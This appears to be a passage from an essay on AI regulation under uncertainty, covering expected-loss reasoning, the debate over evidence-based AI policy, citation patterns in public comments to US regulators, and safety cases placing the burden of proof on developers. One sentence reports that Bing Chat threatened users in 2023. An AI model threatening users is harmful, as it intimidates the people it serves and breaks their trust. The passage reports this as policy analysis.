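If the harm is slow to arrive, waiting is much better than acting permanently, because there is a 90 percent chance that the study will show the $2 billion to be unnecessary. The study would be worth up to $1.32 billion. With these numbers, waiting becomes worse than acting at once when the chance of irreversible harm during the study exceeds 37.5 percent. The temporary measure does well in both cases only if it really is temporary.

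Waiting has this value only if somebody uses the time to learn something. If nobody runs the study, decision-makers will face the same choice a year later and will have taken the risk for nothing.

Measures can also be hard to reverse, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective ones. One possible example is rules that apply only to models trained with computing power above a set amount. Developers have since found ways to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a model below the limit may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

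The rule works badly for extreme losses. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion loss has an expected loss of $100 million, so the rule would justify spending nearly that much on any disaster somebody can imagine. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by intuition, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of how the disaster would happen before putting a probability into the formula.

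### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Several prominent people have argued that governments should hold AI rules to a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote some of them and argue against their position. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new regulatory regime until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

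Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more fundamentally that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the expected-loss rule lacks one of its inputs. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide, and if it rejects a measure with a 4 percent threshold, it is acting as though the probability were below 4 percent. The objection is a better argument against precise numbers, and against expensive measures that depend on them, than against taking any precautions.

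Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will systematically miss some risks. Companies disclose selectively. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and harms without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

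They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns that delayed regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show how often they are mistaken, because it only includes cases where the danger turned out to be real. Estimating that would also require counting suspected dangers that turned out not to be real.

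Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation limits how they do it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they say it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. In February 2025, they counted nine of 15 such rules fully in place in the European Union and one each in the United Kingdom and the United States.

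Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help a plaintiff in court. That incentive makes messages that would settle whether haste caused an accident even rarer.

Casper and colleagues underestimate how burdensome process rules can be. They reasonably call the burden of mistakenly registering a model negligible, but their list also includes independent risk assessments and continuous monitoring. If outside assessors are scarce, a developer might have to wait for one, which would delay releases just as a substantive rule would. How governments write these rules determines whether they are the low-burden temporary measure in the example above.

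The other side is less opposed to early action than the dispute suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". They proposed research on the marginal risk of AI and a blueprint for matching policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues call the proposals unworkably vague, and point out that five of the 17 authors had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

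The same 17 people and three others wrote about the subject again in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. Bommasani's own paper that year treats producing evidence, summarising it and reaching consensus on it as separate tasks, and argues that nobody yet does the last of these for AI policy. It recommends learning from the United Nations' climate panel, which links its terms for uncertainty to fixed ranges of probability and publishes dissenting views.

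The blueprint could be valuable if governments made it specific. A government might announce that it will impose a particular restriction if incidents of a given kind exceed a set rate. As with preregistration in research, neither side could then change the standard after seeing the results. This would also answer the suspicion that people who ask for more evidence will never accept any amount.

### The evidence that reaches US regulators

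If industry asks for evidence, it is fair to check how much it supplies. US agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and some other files, then used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

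Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. About 42 percent of research citations were to preprints (papers that hadn't yet passed peer review), and this share didn't differ reliably between the groups.

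Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made more than half of all the self-citations. These 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of commenters flooding regulators with their own material comes from a few organisations rather than from industry as a whole.

Their further claim that the low rate of citation by businesses "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy goes too far. Their business category includes any firm that sent a substantial comment, and the firms that call for strict standards may not be the ones that cite little. A citation count also doesn't measure the value of evidence. A laboratory that described an unpublished internal test might cite nothing and still tell the regulator more than a commenter with fifty footnotes.

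It is equally doubtful that citing many kinds of source makes civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to policymakers. An advocate can cite fifty sources that all support one policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their citations or whether regulators took any notice. The study is good evidence about who cites what, and it suggests that regulators can't rely on public comments to learn what the laboratories know.

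### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator won't tolerate a release with more than a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the evidence puts that chance between 0.01 and 1 percent. The company can release the model if the regulator has to prove that it is too dangerous, but not if the company has to prove that it is safe enough.

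*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The burden of proof is on the developer, who writes the case for an evaluator, such as a regulator, to assess. Six industries in the United Kingdom already use safety cases. The paper gives 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe and recommends lower limits for worse catastrophes.

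The expected-loss rule gives a reason for such limits. If a release would bring society $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the release is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the limit falls to 0.01 percent.

A company can't rely on its record to show that the risk of catastrophe per release is below 0.1 percent, because it would need almost 3,000 similar releases without a catastrophe to show this with 95 percent confidence. The developer therefore has to argue from how the system works, by listing the unacceptable outcomes, working out how each could come about, and showing that each route is unlikely. If there are five routes and the total probability has to stay below 0.1 percent, the routes must average less than 0.02 percent each.

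The developer of a weak model might argue that it can't cause a catastrophe. To test this, testers think of ways someone could use the model to do great harm, and design tasks the model would have to be able to do before it could help. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, that supports the argument. The argument is still open to doubt because the testers may have missed some ways the model could be used to do harm.

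Placing the burden of proof on developers makes sense because they hold the data. A company that benefits from withholding results under ordinary rules would have to publish or share them to get approval, though it could choose the most favourable ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that they consider arguments from both sides. They also want auditors to keep checking after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

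The main objection is that the demand may be impossible to meet. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A strict limit of 0.1 percent might then amount to a ban on the most capable models, including many that would have been safe. People who think a catastrophe is a serious possibility want the rule to have that effect. Others could accept a strict burden of proof for models with dangerous abilities and a lighter one for the rest, which would at least limit the strict rule's drawbacks to releases where a mistake could be irreversible.
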